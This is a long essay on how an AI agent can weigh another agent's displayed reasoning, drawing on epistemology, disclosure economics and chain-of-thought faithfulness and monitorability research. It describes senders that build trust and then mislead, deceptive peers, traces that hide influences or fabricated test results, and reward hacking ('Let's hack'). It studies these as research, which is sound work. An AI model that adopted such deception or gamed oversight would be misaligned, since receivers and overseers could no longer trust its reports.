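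The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier think that arguments are useful precisely when listeners don't trust the speaker enough to take her word. If they are right, a listener can judge an argument on its merits instead of judging its source. Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against misinformation, some of which concern the source and some the content. A speaker whose word isn't enough can display her reasons, and the listener can then check whether they hold together and fit with what he already believes. Mercier writes that this allows messages to get through "even in the absence of sufficient trust".

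Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, disagrees. She treats arguing as a kind of exchange, in which people with limited time choose whom to deal with. A listener who suspects that a speaker means to mislead her can reasonably assume that the speaker's arguments are defective, much as she would assume that a dishonest dealer's car is. Dutilh Novaes adds that an argument of the form "A, therefore B" asserts three things: A, B, and that A supports B. The listener may be no better able to verify that A supports B than to verify A, since checking the inference can take specialist knowledge and people are rather bad at evaluating arguments.

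The payment case supports her view. The inference from "the program releases its lock too early" to "this explains the failures" depends on how often the system actually lets another process in at that moment. An agent that doesn't know this has to take the inference on trust along with the count, even though the sentence reads like an argument. Mercier is right about cases where checking is easy, such as the factorisation 89 × 97 or a proof that a kernel can verify. In other cases, an agent that asks for reasons often has to take several claims on trust instead of one.

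Dutilh Novaes draws on sociological research on exchange to identify a drawback of relying on trusted sources. In uncertain conditions, people stay with partners who have proved trustworthy and pass up better deals with partners they haven't tried. Likewise, an agent that reads only messages from senders it already trusts won't discover that a new sender is better.

### Starting from the sender's record

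If fluency is weak evidence and checking is impractical, the receiver can start with how often the sender has been right about similar questions. Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can score answers she wasn't competent to judge when they were given, because many questions become easy later. An ordinary person in 2000 could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, someone who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell that it is running again. The software company could log every diagnosis and note whether the fault stopped after the repair.

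Suppose the log holds 100 of the sender's earlier diagnoses of similar faults, of which 80 were right. Before reading the page, the second agent should be 80% confident in the new diagnosis, or odds of 4 to 1. It then reads the page and finds it clear and free of visible errors. It should not count the page as independent confirmation of the diagnosis, because both come from the same sender. If another agent had investigated independently, and would confirm 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones, its agreement would multiply the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

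The sender produced both the answer and the displayed reasoning, and whatever misled it about the answer has probably shaped the reasoning too. Suppose a log of 100 diagnoses shows that clear reasoning accompanied 76 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 94 diagnoses with clear reasoning, 76 (81%) were right, so seeing clear reasoning should raise the receiver's confidence by one percentage point, from 80% to 81%. A receiver that treated the reasoning as independent testimony would expect about 6 errors in every 100 diagnoses with clear reasoning, when the actual rate is about 19.

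Goldman works out the general rule for two experts who agree, and it applies equally to an answer *A* and a supporting page *T*. If *H* is the hypothesis that the diagnosis is right, then

$$\frac{P(A,T\mid H)}{P(A,T\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(T\mid A,H)}{P(T\mid A,\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction measures how much evidence the page adds once the receiver knows the answer. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A disciple is as certain to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right, so the fraction is 1, and a thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's word. A disciple's agreement is also worthless as evidence if he follows the guru only 40% of the time, provided he does so equally often whether the guru is right or wrong.

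| What the receiver sees besides the answer | Chance of seeing it if the answer is right | Chance if it is wrong | Multiplies the odds by | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear page from the sender in the example | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 81% |
| A clear page from a sender that often shows doubt when it is wrong | 90% | 45% | 2 | 89% |
| Agreement from an independent agent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

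So a trace can be worth reading even if the receiver checks none of its steps, as long as the sender's traces tend to look different when the sender is wrong. The receiver can use the log to find out whether they do. The sender's habits don't matter for steps that the receiver checks itself, such as the point about lines 212 and 215.

Similar reasoning applies when a third agent endorses the diagnosis. If that agent runs on the same model and only skims the page, it is close to being a disciple, and its agreement adds little evidence. Goldman allows that agreement adds some evidence when someone hears another person's reasons, looks for objections that person never considered, and finds that the objections fail. So if an agent had really tried to refute the diagnosis, its agreement would add some evidence, even though it started from the sender's page.

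A short track record is weak evidence. If the receiver begins by regarding every possible accuracy rate as equally likely, five right answers out of five should make it only 6/7, or about 86%, confident that the next will be right. It is also unclear which questions count as similar, since a sender may be excellent on database faults and poor on timing faults. And a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, after which the log no longer describes the current source. A source can also be reliable before it has a record, as Hinchman's clock is once repaired, but the receiver of its first reading has less evidence that it is.

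### Training agents to use a record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn to weigh their peers by past performance. They began with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Each prompt contained five earlier rounds of questions and responses, then a new question with both peers' responses. After training that rewarded correct final answers, Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, solved 73.0% of a set of mathematics problems when given only the peers' current answers, and 86.5% when given their reasoning too.

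The researchers tested whether the model was using the peers' records by swapping their roles on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that trusted the record would have done badly. When the model could see the reasoning, its accuracy fell only to 81.1%, and on a set of programming problems it rose from 86.5% to 89.2%. The model had been judging the responses themselves and mostly ignoring the record.

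To address this, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the model saw only the history and wrote a profile of how reliable each peer was, so a persuasive response to the new question couldn't influence the profile. In the second, it saw the profile instead of the history, along with the new question and the peers' responses. During training, the model also earned a reward for correctly naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage. Qwen 2.5-3B then solved every test problem in both sets when it could see the reasoning.

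A harder test used eight models and four peers. Two were small models that had gone through the training, and the other six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, followed the two-stage procedure without that training. In one condition, the peers were four different models of very unequal ability, all trying to answer correctly. In the other, a single model wrote all four responses, justifying the right answer in one and inserting small errors into the other three so that they reached wrong answers. The table shows how much the two-stage procedure with a named peer improved on a method that ignored history when the peers' reasoning was visible, averaged over the eight models.

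| Question set | Four honest peers of unequal ability | One honest peer and three deceptive ones |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (90 questions) | +2.5 points | +9.7 points |
| GPQA, a set of hard science questions (40 questions) | −0.3 points | +6.6 points |

The record made little difference when the peers were honest, probably because weak models' reasoning looks weak even without a record. It helped much more when one model had written all the responses, so that right and wrong answers came with equally competent prose. Goldman's inference from performance to expertise fails in this situation. Without a record, reading the deceptive peers' reasoning could even lower accuracy. On GPQA, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 87.5% with the answers alone to 75.0% with the reasoning added. With the two-stage procedure, it scored 85.0% in both cases.

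The question sets are small (one GPQA question is worth 2.5 points), and the deceptive condition favors the method because one peer was always right and the model only had to identify it. Few real senders are so consistent. A receiver that trusts a sender's record can also be misled when the sender's reliability changes. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, the performance of Gemini 3 Flash, now using the two-stage procedure, dropped by more than 40%. A sender could exploit this by answering easy questions correctly until the receiver relied on it, then misleading the receiver on a question that mattered. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying too heavily on peers that later fail or become compromised, and leave changing reliability to future research.

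## The view that displayed reasoning is advocacy and should be discounted

A sender that earns trust on easy questions in order to mislead on an important one will have an excellent record until it does so. On the advocacy view, a receiver should therefore also consider what the sender is trying to make it believe, and give less weight to reasons from a sender that gains by winning acceptance. An AI agent can be biased toward winning acceptance without anything like a human motive, for example if its developers trained it on whether graders accepted its answers. A sender can also mislead without lying, by choosing which true statements the receiver hears.

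### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky, who argued that a full argument leaves its author's authority with little to add, also wrote a well-known case for suspicion. He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs are evidence of which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond than on an empty one. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, who will argue that the higher bidder's box holds the diamond. The arguer writes that conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then lists above it every sign in its favour and leaves out the rest.

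Once the arguer has written down the conclusion, nothing they add above it can make it more likely to be true. The conclusion shows only which owner paid the arguer more. A curious person might list all the signs before working out a conclusion and produce a similar page, but different signs would have led them to a different conclusion. The post-hoc explanations that Palod and colleagues tested were like the arguer's, because the answer came first.

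The blue stamp is still a real sign, and a buyer who can't inspect the boxes has to decide how much weight to give it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky considers an arguer who may say only true things but can leave things out. A buyer who just added up the reported signs would end up believing whatever the arguer chose. Yudkowsky argues that the buyer should instead update on the fact that the arguer reported these signs, given how the arguer chooses what to say.

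He illustrates the point with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, door 3 now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the right one, the prize must be behind door 1.

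### Three favourable signs out of ten

LessWrong's entry *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. To see how much this selection can matter, suppose ten independent signs bear on a claim. Each has a 60% chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The sender has seen all ten and truthfully reports that three particular signs are favourable.

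A receiver that takes the report at face value multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each sign, or about 3.4 for all three signs. This update is correct only if the sender chose the signs without regard to how they turned out.

| How the sender decides what to report | Chance of this report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
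| Picks three signs at random and reports how they turned out | 21.6% | 6.4% | 3.4 | 77% |
| Shows three favourable signs whenever it has at least three | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Shows every favourable sign it has | 4.2% | 21.5% | 0.20 | 16% |

If a sender has twenty signs to choose from and shows three favourable ones whenever it can, it will nearly always find three, even for a false claim. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.004, so the three signs would be almost no evidence that the claim is true. An agent that has spent six hours collecting logs could similarly find three supporting facts for almost any claim.

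If a sender checks ten signs and reports three that favour its claim, and it would have reported every favourable sign, then the other seven must have been unfavourable and the report counts against the claim. In this example, each reported sign multiplies the receiver's odds on the claim by 1.5, and each missing one divides them by 1.5. Reporting five signs would leave the odds unchanged, and reporting eight would multiply them by about 11.

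Usually the receiver doesn't know how the sender decides. If it thought the three policies in the table were equally likely, the report would have a ratio of 1.12 and would raise the receiver's confidence from 50% to 53%.

Large language models seem fairly good at updating on evidence taken at face value. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models received the evidence over three rounds, starting with the items that most favoured one side. When the items were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with what Bayes' rule predicts. But the court had seen all the evidence by the third round, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would allow for evidence a prosecutor had withheld.

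### When silence gives the sender away

Economists have studied this kind of discounting since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can hide facts but can't fake them. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing one model's low lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders what the other charts would have shown.

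In the simplest version of the theory, hiding information doesn't work. Suppose machines have grades from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and each seller has a certificate of the grade that they can show or withhold. Buyers pay whatever they expect the grade to be. If every seller withheld the certificate, buyers would pay 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect the remaining machines to have grades from 1 to 5 and pay 3 for them, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates too. The price without a certificate falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs. Buyers can then infer that a machine has a grade of 1 if its seller withholds the certificate.

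The argument requires buyers to know that a certificate exists. If half the sellers never had their machines graded, and buyers can't tell which ones, the price of a machine with no disclosed grade settles at about 4.6. Sellers whose machines were graded 1 to 4 can then hide among those who have no grade to show.

Buyers also have to be suspicious enough, and people often aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple disclosure game. As expected, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were too trusting about what had been withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

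In the payment case, the sender left out two runs in which the fault appeared with only one process running. The second agent may not know whether the sender tried any such runs, so it can infer little from their absence. The company could fix this by requiring every diagnosis to include the result of a single-process run. A missing result would then be as informative as a missing certificate.

### Choosing the test

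Even when disclosure is compulsory, an advocate has some room to persuade. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation but decides what to investigate. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she acquits everyone.

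With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50%, which in the model is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

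The judge in this example has already discounted correctly, but it doesn't help her. She convicts all the guilty and 43% of the innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the case.

A receiver can get better evidence from senders who know its standard is strict, provided better evidence is available. Suppose the law forbade conviction below a 90% probability of guilt, and the prosecutor could still design any investigation he liked. His best choice would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and only about 3 innocent ones, and the judge would be right about 97 times in 100. The receiver can also choose the test itself. Two hundred runs with two processes might produce failures whatever the cause, so the second agent could ask for runs with the lock held until after the write.

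### Choosing the interpretation

An advocate may also offer only an interpretation of the evidence, without changing the evidence itself. Much displayed reasoning does this, since the second agent already has the code and the logs. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) describe an investor judging an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. If the chance of success is constant and the investor had no idea beforehand what it was, she should give the next startup a 57% chance. A persuader who wants her to invest suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

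In the model, the investor adopts whichever story makes the known record more probable. This sequence of results has a probability of 1.7% if the chance of success never changed and 8.3% if it changed after the second startup. She therefore adopts the persuader's story of a change, even though she also has the other account, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam stipulate is true.

The investor didn't allow for the fact that the persuader had looked at the record before deciding where to put the change. She could have allowed for it by deciding beforehand how plausible each story was. If she had given a 90% probability to the chance never changing, and split the remaining 10% equally among the four points where it could have changed, the same record would have led her to an estimate of about 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can't do this, because they don't think of stories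 until somebody supplies one. That seems to describe a receiver that reads a diagnosis before looking for alternatives.

A story that makes the facts unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds. A single successful free throw won't convince anyone that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws all the time. False stories are most persuasive when the data are noisy, as with a fault that appears in 14 out of 200 runs, because the true account then fits any particular record rather badly.

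### The feeling of clarity

An advocate also gains if the receiver stops checking too soon. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people use a feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought enough. A manipulator who can produce that feeling can end an inquiry before it reaches the flaws. Nguyen compares the result to a Potemkin village, where convincing fronts are enough if nobody goes inside. Honest explainers are at a disadvantage because they have to keep to the facts, even when the facts are untidy.

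Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and doesn't regard the habit as foolish. He cites the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of understanding is a good guide to truth where true statements outnumber false ones. A receiver whose senders are nearly always right may lose little by trusting what reads easily. The habit is riskier where mistakes stay hidden. Bridge builders learn that their theory is wrong when bridges fall down, but moral and social theories have no such clear test. The payment diagnosis is easier to test, since the fault will either stop or continue after the repair.

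Nguyen recommends treating too much clarity as a warning, just as many people have learned to distrust food that tastes engineered. This seems wrong for text from language models, because a model may write just as clearly when it is wrong. A receiver that distrusted clear writing would therefore reject right and wrong answers alike. It would do better to decide which steps to check before reading, so that the prose can't affect how much checking it does.

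### When to ignore a good argument

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, that it is sometimes right to give an argument no weight. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's drastic revision of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

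Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive, and their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, an argument's convincingness is not evidence, and he should keep the belief he started with.

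A reader can use this to detect a high false acceptance rate without knowing any of the answers. Someone convinced by five incompatible theories must be wrong about at least four. The software company could test its second agent the same way, by giving it well-written cases for several incompatible diagnoses, each in a separate session, and counting how many it accepts.

Alexander ignores arguments only in notoriously deceptive fields that he knows little about, and elsewhere he mostly trusts his own reasoning. He thinks uneducated people are right to be warier, since any smooth talker could otherwise convince them of anything. But he admits that although people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

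Discounting displayed reasoning also requires a sensible fallback. Alexander can defer to the archaeologists, while the second agent can rely on the sender's record, if there is one. Otherwise, it may have to investigate the fault itself.

### How far to discount

A false claim is usually harder to defend than a true one, so an advocate's case has some value as evidence. In the example with ten signs, suppose the receiver refuses to accept a claim until the sender has shown seven favourable signs. Senders can do this for 38% of true claims and 5.5% of false ones, a ratio of 7.0. Taken at face value, seven signs would give a ratio of 17, so the receiver still has to discount the case, but it remains good evidence. A weak case can also count against a claim. If a sender with full access and six hours offers nothing better than a suspicious-looking timestamp, the second agent should probably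 become less confident in the diagnosis.

This reply depends on the sender having to tell the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to lie. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against them. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

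The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, did about as well in both directions. After the researchers instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them. The share of explicitly false statements among its factual claims in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%.

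Truth had an advantage once the model could no longer invent evidence freely. The remaining 4.6 points roughly measure what a mostly truthful but selective advocate can achieve, although some of that effect may have come from the remaining false statements. A receiver should therefore check a sample of the sender's facts before considering which facts are missing, because allowing for selection helps little if the sender made up the evidence.

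Discounting can also become an excuse, and Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument simply because somebody selected it. A person who already cares about a question probably knows the best arguments for their own side, so a one-sided argument from the other side gives them no reason to think their own side has further evidence they haven't seen. The evidence in that argument still counts, even though it was selected. Yudkowsky thinks suspicion is much more appropriate when someone is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

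Nguyen describes what happens when people distrust every outside source. A broadcaster tells his followers that a corrupt press will accuse him of falsifying information. When the press does accuse him, his prediction comes true, and his followers trust him more. An agent that treated all displayed reasoning as advocacy would not be misled by bad arguments, but it also couldn't use good ones to correct its mistakes.

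Ideally, then, the receiver would discount each argument by exactly the right amount. Abram Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) explains why no real reasoner can always do so. Suppose the receiver is certain that the sender says only true things. If the sender ever says *X*, then *X* is true, so the receiver must think *X* at least as probable as the sender's ever saying it:

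$$P(X)\geq P(\text{the sender ever says }X)$$

This ties the receiver's beliefs about the world to everything the sender might say in future. Demski argues that if the statements can be about mathematics and the receiver allows for a wide enough range of possible senders, no computable set of beliefs can be consistent in this way for every statement. The difficulty remains even when the possibilities the receiver considers include an exact description of the sender.

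Demski's result doesn't affect small problems like the ten signs, where the whole calculation takes a few lines. For anything larger, the receiver needs a rough estimate of how the sender chose what to show, and the kind of text gives some indication of this. A model explaining a finished answer has already reached its conclusion, while a model writing a reasoning trace may still be working toward one and may include its failed attempts.

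## The view that a trace is a record of how the answer was produced

Suppose the second agent receives the sender's reasoning trace from the payment investigation instead of a finished report. In the trace, the sender suspects the network, drops that idea after one test, and only then looks at the lock on line 212. A finished report would probably leave out the network. People who read traces as records value them for this kind of detail, much as they might value a laboratory notebook. They also think a trace is useful only to the extent that it accurately records how the answer was produced.

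### Right answers and true histories

A trace is faithful if it shows how the model reached its answer, whether or not it shows that the answer is right. If a model decides that 8,633 is prime because it ends in 3, and writes that down, its trace is faithful but its reasoning is bad. Another model might find "not prime" in an answer file that somebody left in its working folder, then write 89 × 97 = 8,633 as if it had found the factors first. That trace is unfaithful, but it contains a valid proof, and a receiver can check the multiplication without knowing about the file.

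The history matters more when the receiver can't check the steps. If the trace shows that the sender never ran the 200 tests and made up the 14 failures, the receiver should stop relying on the failure count. The history also matters to whoever is responsible for the sender, because a model that copies answers from files will fail when there is no file.

Researchers don't all use "faithful" in this sense. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) applies it to traces in which each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing, which is closer to asking whether the reasoning is good. One of its results still matters to anyone who reads a trace as a record, because it suggests that gaps are hard to notice when the remaining text reads well. Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, deleted steps from the middle, and asked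 three AI models to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the ratings still averaged about 3.

### Why hard problems push reasoning into the text

The best reason to think that a trace records anything comes from the way language models work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sets out the argument. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. What a late layer computes can reach an early layer only through the token that the model writes and then reads. A calculation with enough steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text at some point, just as most people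 need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

This shows only that the text carries information the model uses. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand the text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the trace as people do. They call these two features together the "externalized reasoning property".

They distinguish this need to write things down from a tendency to do so. Models often write out what they are doing even when they don't need to, and some traces have contained phrases such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This tendency helps anyone looking for misbehaviour, but a model could lose it.

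The argument also gives a receiver less reason to discount a trace as advocacy. Developers have typically rewarded reasoning models for their final answers without grading the trace, so training has not directly selected traces for persuasiveness. However, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training can affect traces indirectly.

Korbak and colleagues don't expect a trace to be a complete record. They are interested in monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace that omits most of the computation may still show that an agent invented a test result. But Korbak and colleagues admit that on a hard problem, the written steps could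 all look harmless while an incriminating step that took little work is left out.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, an experimenter needs to know something about how the model reached its answer without relying on the trace. One way is to introduce a known influence. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, then checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint in cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the features changed the answer. Developers had not yet begun training models specifically to reason at length, so the result is a poor guide to current traces.

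In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) analysed a newer version of the test, run in February and March 2026 on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download. The hints included a supposed opinion from a professor and an answer in the question's metadata. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Young used three classifiers to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The first searched for 38 patterns of wording and found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of the traces. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the traces that the search had missed, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and gave a figure of 69.7%.

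The classifiers disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The search and panel together found acknowledgments in 97% of those traces, while Sonnet found them in only 54%. Nearly all the traces mentioned the opinion, so the classifiers disagreed about whether the traces presented it as a reason. A trace might note that a professor favours option B, go through all the options, and settle on B without mentioning the professor again. The ranking of the models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the search and panel, but seventh according to Sonnet.

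Young concludes that nobody can meaningfully compare faithfulness scores from studies that used different classifiers. That seems right, so a receiver can learn very little from a single percentage for a model's faithfulness. Traces do still omit things, though, since even the most generous classifier found no acknowledgment in about 17% of the cases.

Arguably, a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that no trace could mention everything that affected an answer, because it would have to write out the model's entire computation. They require a trace to state only the key factors. If a hint broke a near tie after three pages of real reasoning, those pages would still be an accurate record of most of what happened. This defence is convincing for small nudges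 but much less so for a hint that regularly changes the answer. A single trace can't show which kind of hint the model received, so the experimenter has to run the same question many times and measure the size of the effect.

### Removing the trace

Another type of test alters the trace itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or corrupted them and observed whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer when half its trace is missing, that half probably contributed little. A changed answer shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it did so for the reason a reader would suppose.

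A popular explanation for the missing hints is that the models in earlier experiments could answer the questions without writing anything, so their traces were justifications of answers they already had. If so, traces should become reliable on problems that are too hard to answer without one. To check this, Bürger and colleagues applied both kinds of test to difficult problems, such as medical diagnoses, and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a trace.

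They then compared the model's answers with and without one fact about the patient. Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it has the fact, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The share of right diagnoses that depended on the fact is then at least

$$R=\frac{0.5-0.4}{0.5}=20\%$$

If only 2% of the traces for correct diagnoses describe the fact as an influence, then the model left out that influence in at least nine in ten of the cases where the fact affected the diagnosis.

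The actual results resembled this invented case. In one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that required a trace, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either one. The popular explanation can't account for these omissions, because the models could rarely have reached the answers without writing something. The experiments used four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and larger systems may behave differently.

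Bürger and colleagues think the explanation fails because a model can need a trace for one part of a problem and not for another. For example, it might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units but be able to account for the patient's sex in a single pass through its layers. They predict that traces will be reliable about reasoning that requires many consecutive steps. Results from the MonitorBench benchmark fit this prediction. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the reasoning leading to it.

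In the payment case, the sender's trace should therefore be a fairly good record of how it followed the lock through the code, since that takes many steps. But the fault report may have included an engineer's remark that the cause was "probably the lock again". Being swayed by that remark takes hardly any computation, so the trace may not show it.

### Whether the words mean what they appear to mean

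Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University reject the more basic assumption that the text of a trace means the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path, and a trace from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The trace listed the cells the algorithm considered and the order in which it dealt with them. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program could check every step of the traces the models later wrote, which nobody can do for pages of English.

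The researchers also trained models on shuffled data, in which each maze had its own correct path but the trace from an unrelated maze. They then gave both kinds of model further training that rewarded correct solutions. The table shows how the models did on new mazes of the type they had trained on.

| Type of maze | Traces in the training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes | Mazes solved after further training | Valid traces after further training |
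|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops allowed | Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops allowed | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes and their solutions, without traces, solved only 10.0% of them. Writing a trace therefore helped a lot, even when the trace had nothing to do with the maze. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. In the mazes with loops, further training made the model that had learned from matching traces much better at finding paths but much worse at writing valid traces.

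These results undermine the inference from "the model needs the trace" to "the trace explains the answer". *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to understand this. A model starts a fresh round of computation for every token, and the tokens already written carry the state of the process forward. They can do this regardless of what they mean to an English reader. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use words with meanings that no human reader could work out.

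The maze results give less reason to worry about ordinary traces. The small models had never learned any human language, while Korbak and colleagues base their hopes on habits that models pick up from human writing. The models with swapped traces had also learned from half a million examples in which the trace and the maze were unrelated. Valmeekam and colleagues did get similar results with Qwen3 8B, which had already learned English, but they had fine-tuned it on the same maze data. Their validity test also rejects a whole trace for one illegal step, so a model with 43.4% valid traces may still have got most of its steps right.

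A working agent's trace can also be connected to its actions. If the sender writes that it will open a certain file and the log shows that it did, the words evidently had something to do with the action. The same is true when a model writes "Let's hack" and then exploits a flaw in its test, since coincidence is unlikely. The maze experiments show that a useful trace can be meaningless to its reader, so a receiver needs this kind of evidence before treating any particular trace as a record.

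### Admissions and reassurances

An incomplete trace can still be informative when it contains an admission. If the sender writes that it had no time to run the tests and would estimate the number of failures, the second agent learns something important. If the sender writes that every test ran as planned, the second agent learns much less, because a sender that skipped the tests might have written the same sentence. Korbak and colleagues make this point about safety, warning that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence that the model is harmless.

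The size of this difference depends on two rates. Let *m* be the share of shortcut answers whose traces contain an admission, and *f* the share of honestly produced answers whose traces appear to contain one. An admission multiplies the odds of a shortcut by *m*/*f*, and the absence of one divides them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *m*). In the table, a fifth of the answers come from shortcuts and *f* is 1%.

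| Share of shortcuts that traces admit | Probability of a shortcut after an admission | Probability of a shortcut after a clean trace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 20% |
| 70% | 95% | 7% |
| 95% | 96% | 1% |

The first row resembles the influence of the patient's sex in the diagnosis task, where a clean trace provided almost no evidence. The second row uses roughly the Sonnet average for planted hints. The third might apply to a shortcut that requires long planning, such as a complicated way of cheating on a test. A clean trace is then good evidence, provided the model can't do the planning without writing it out.

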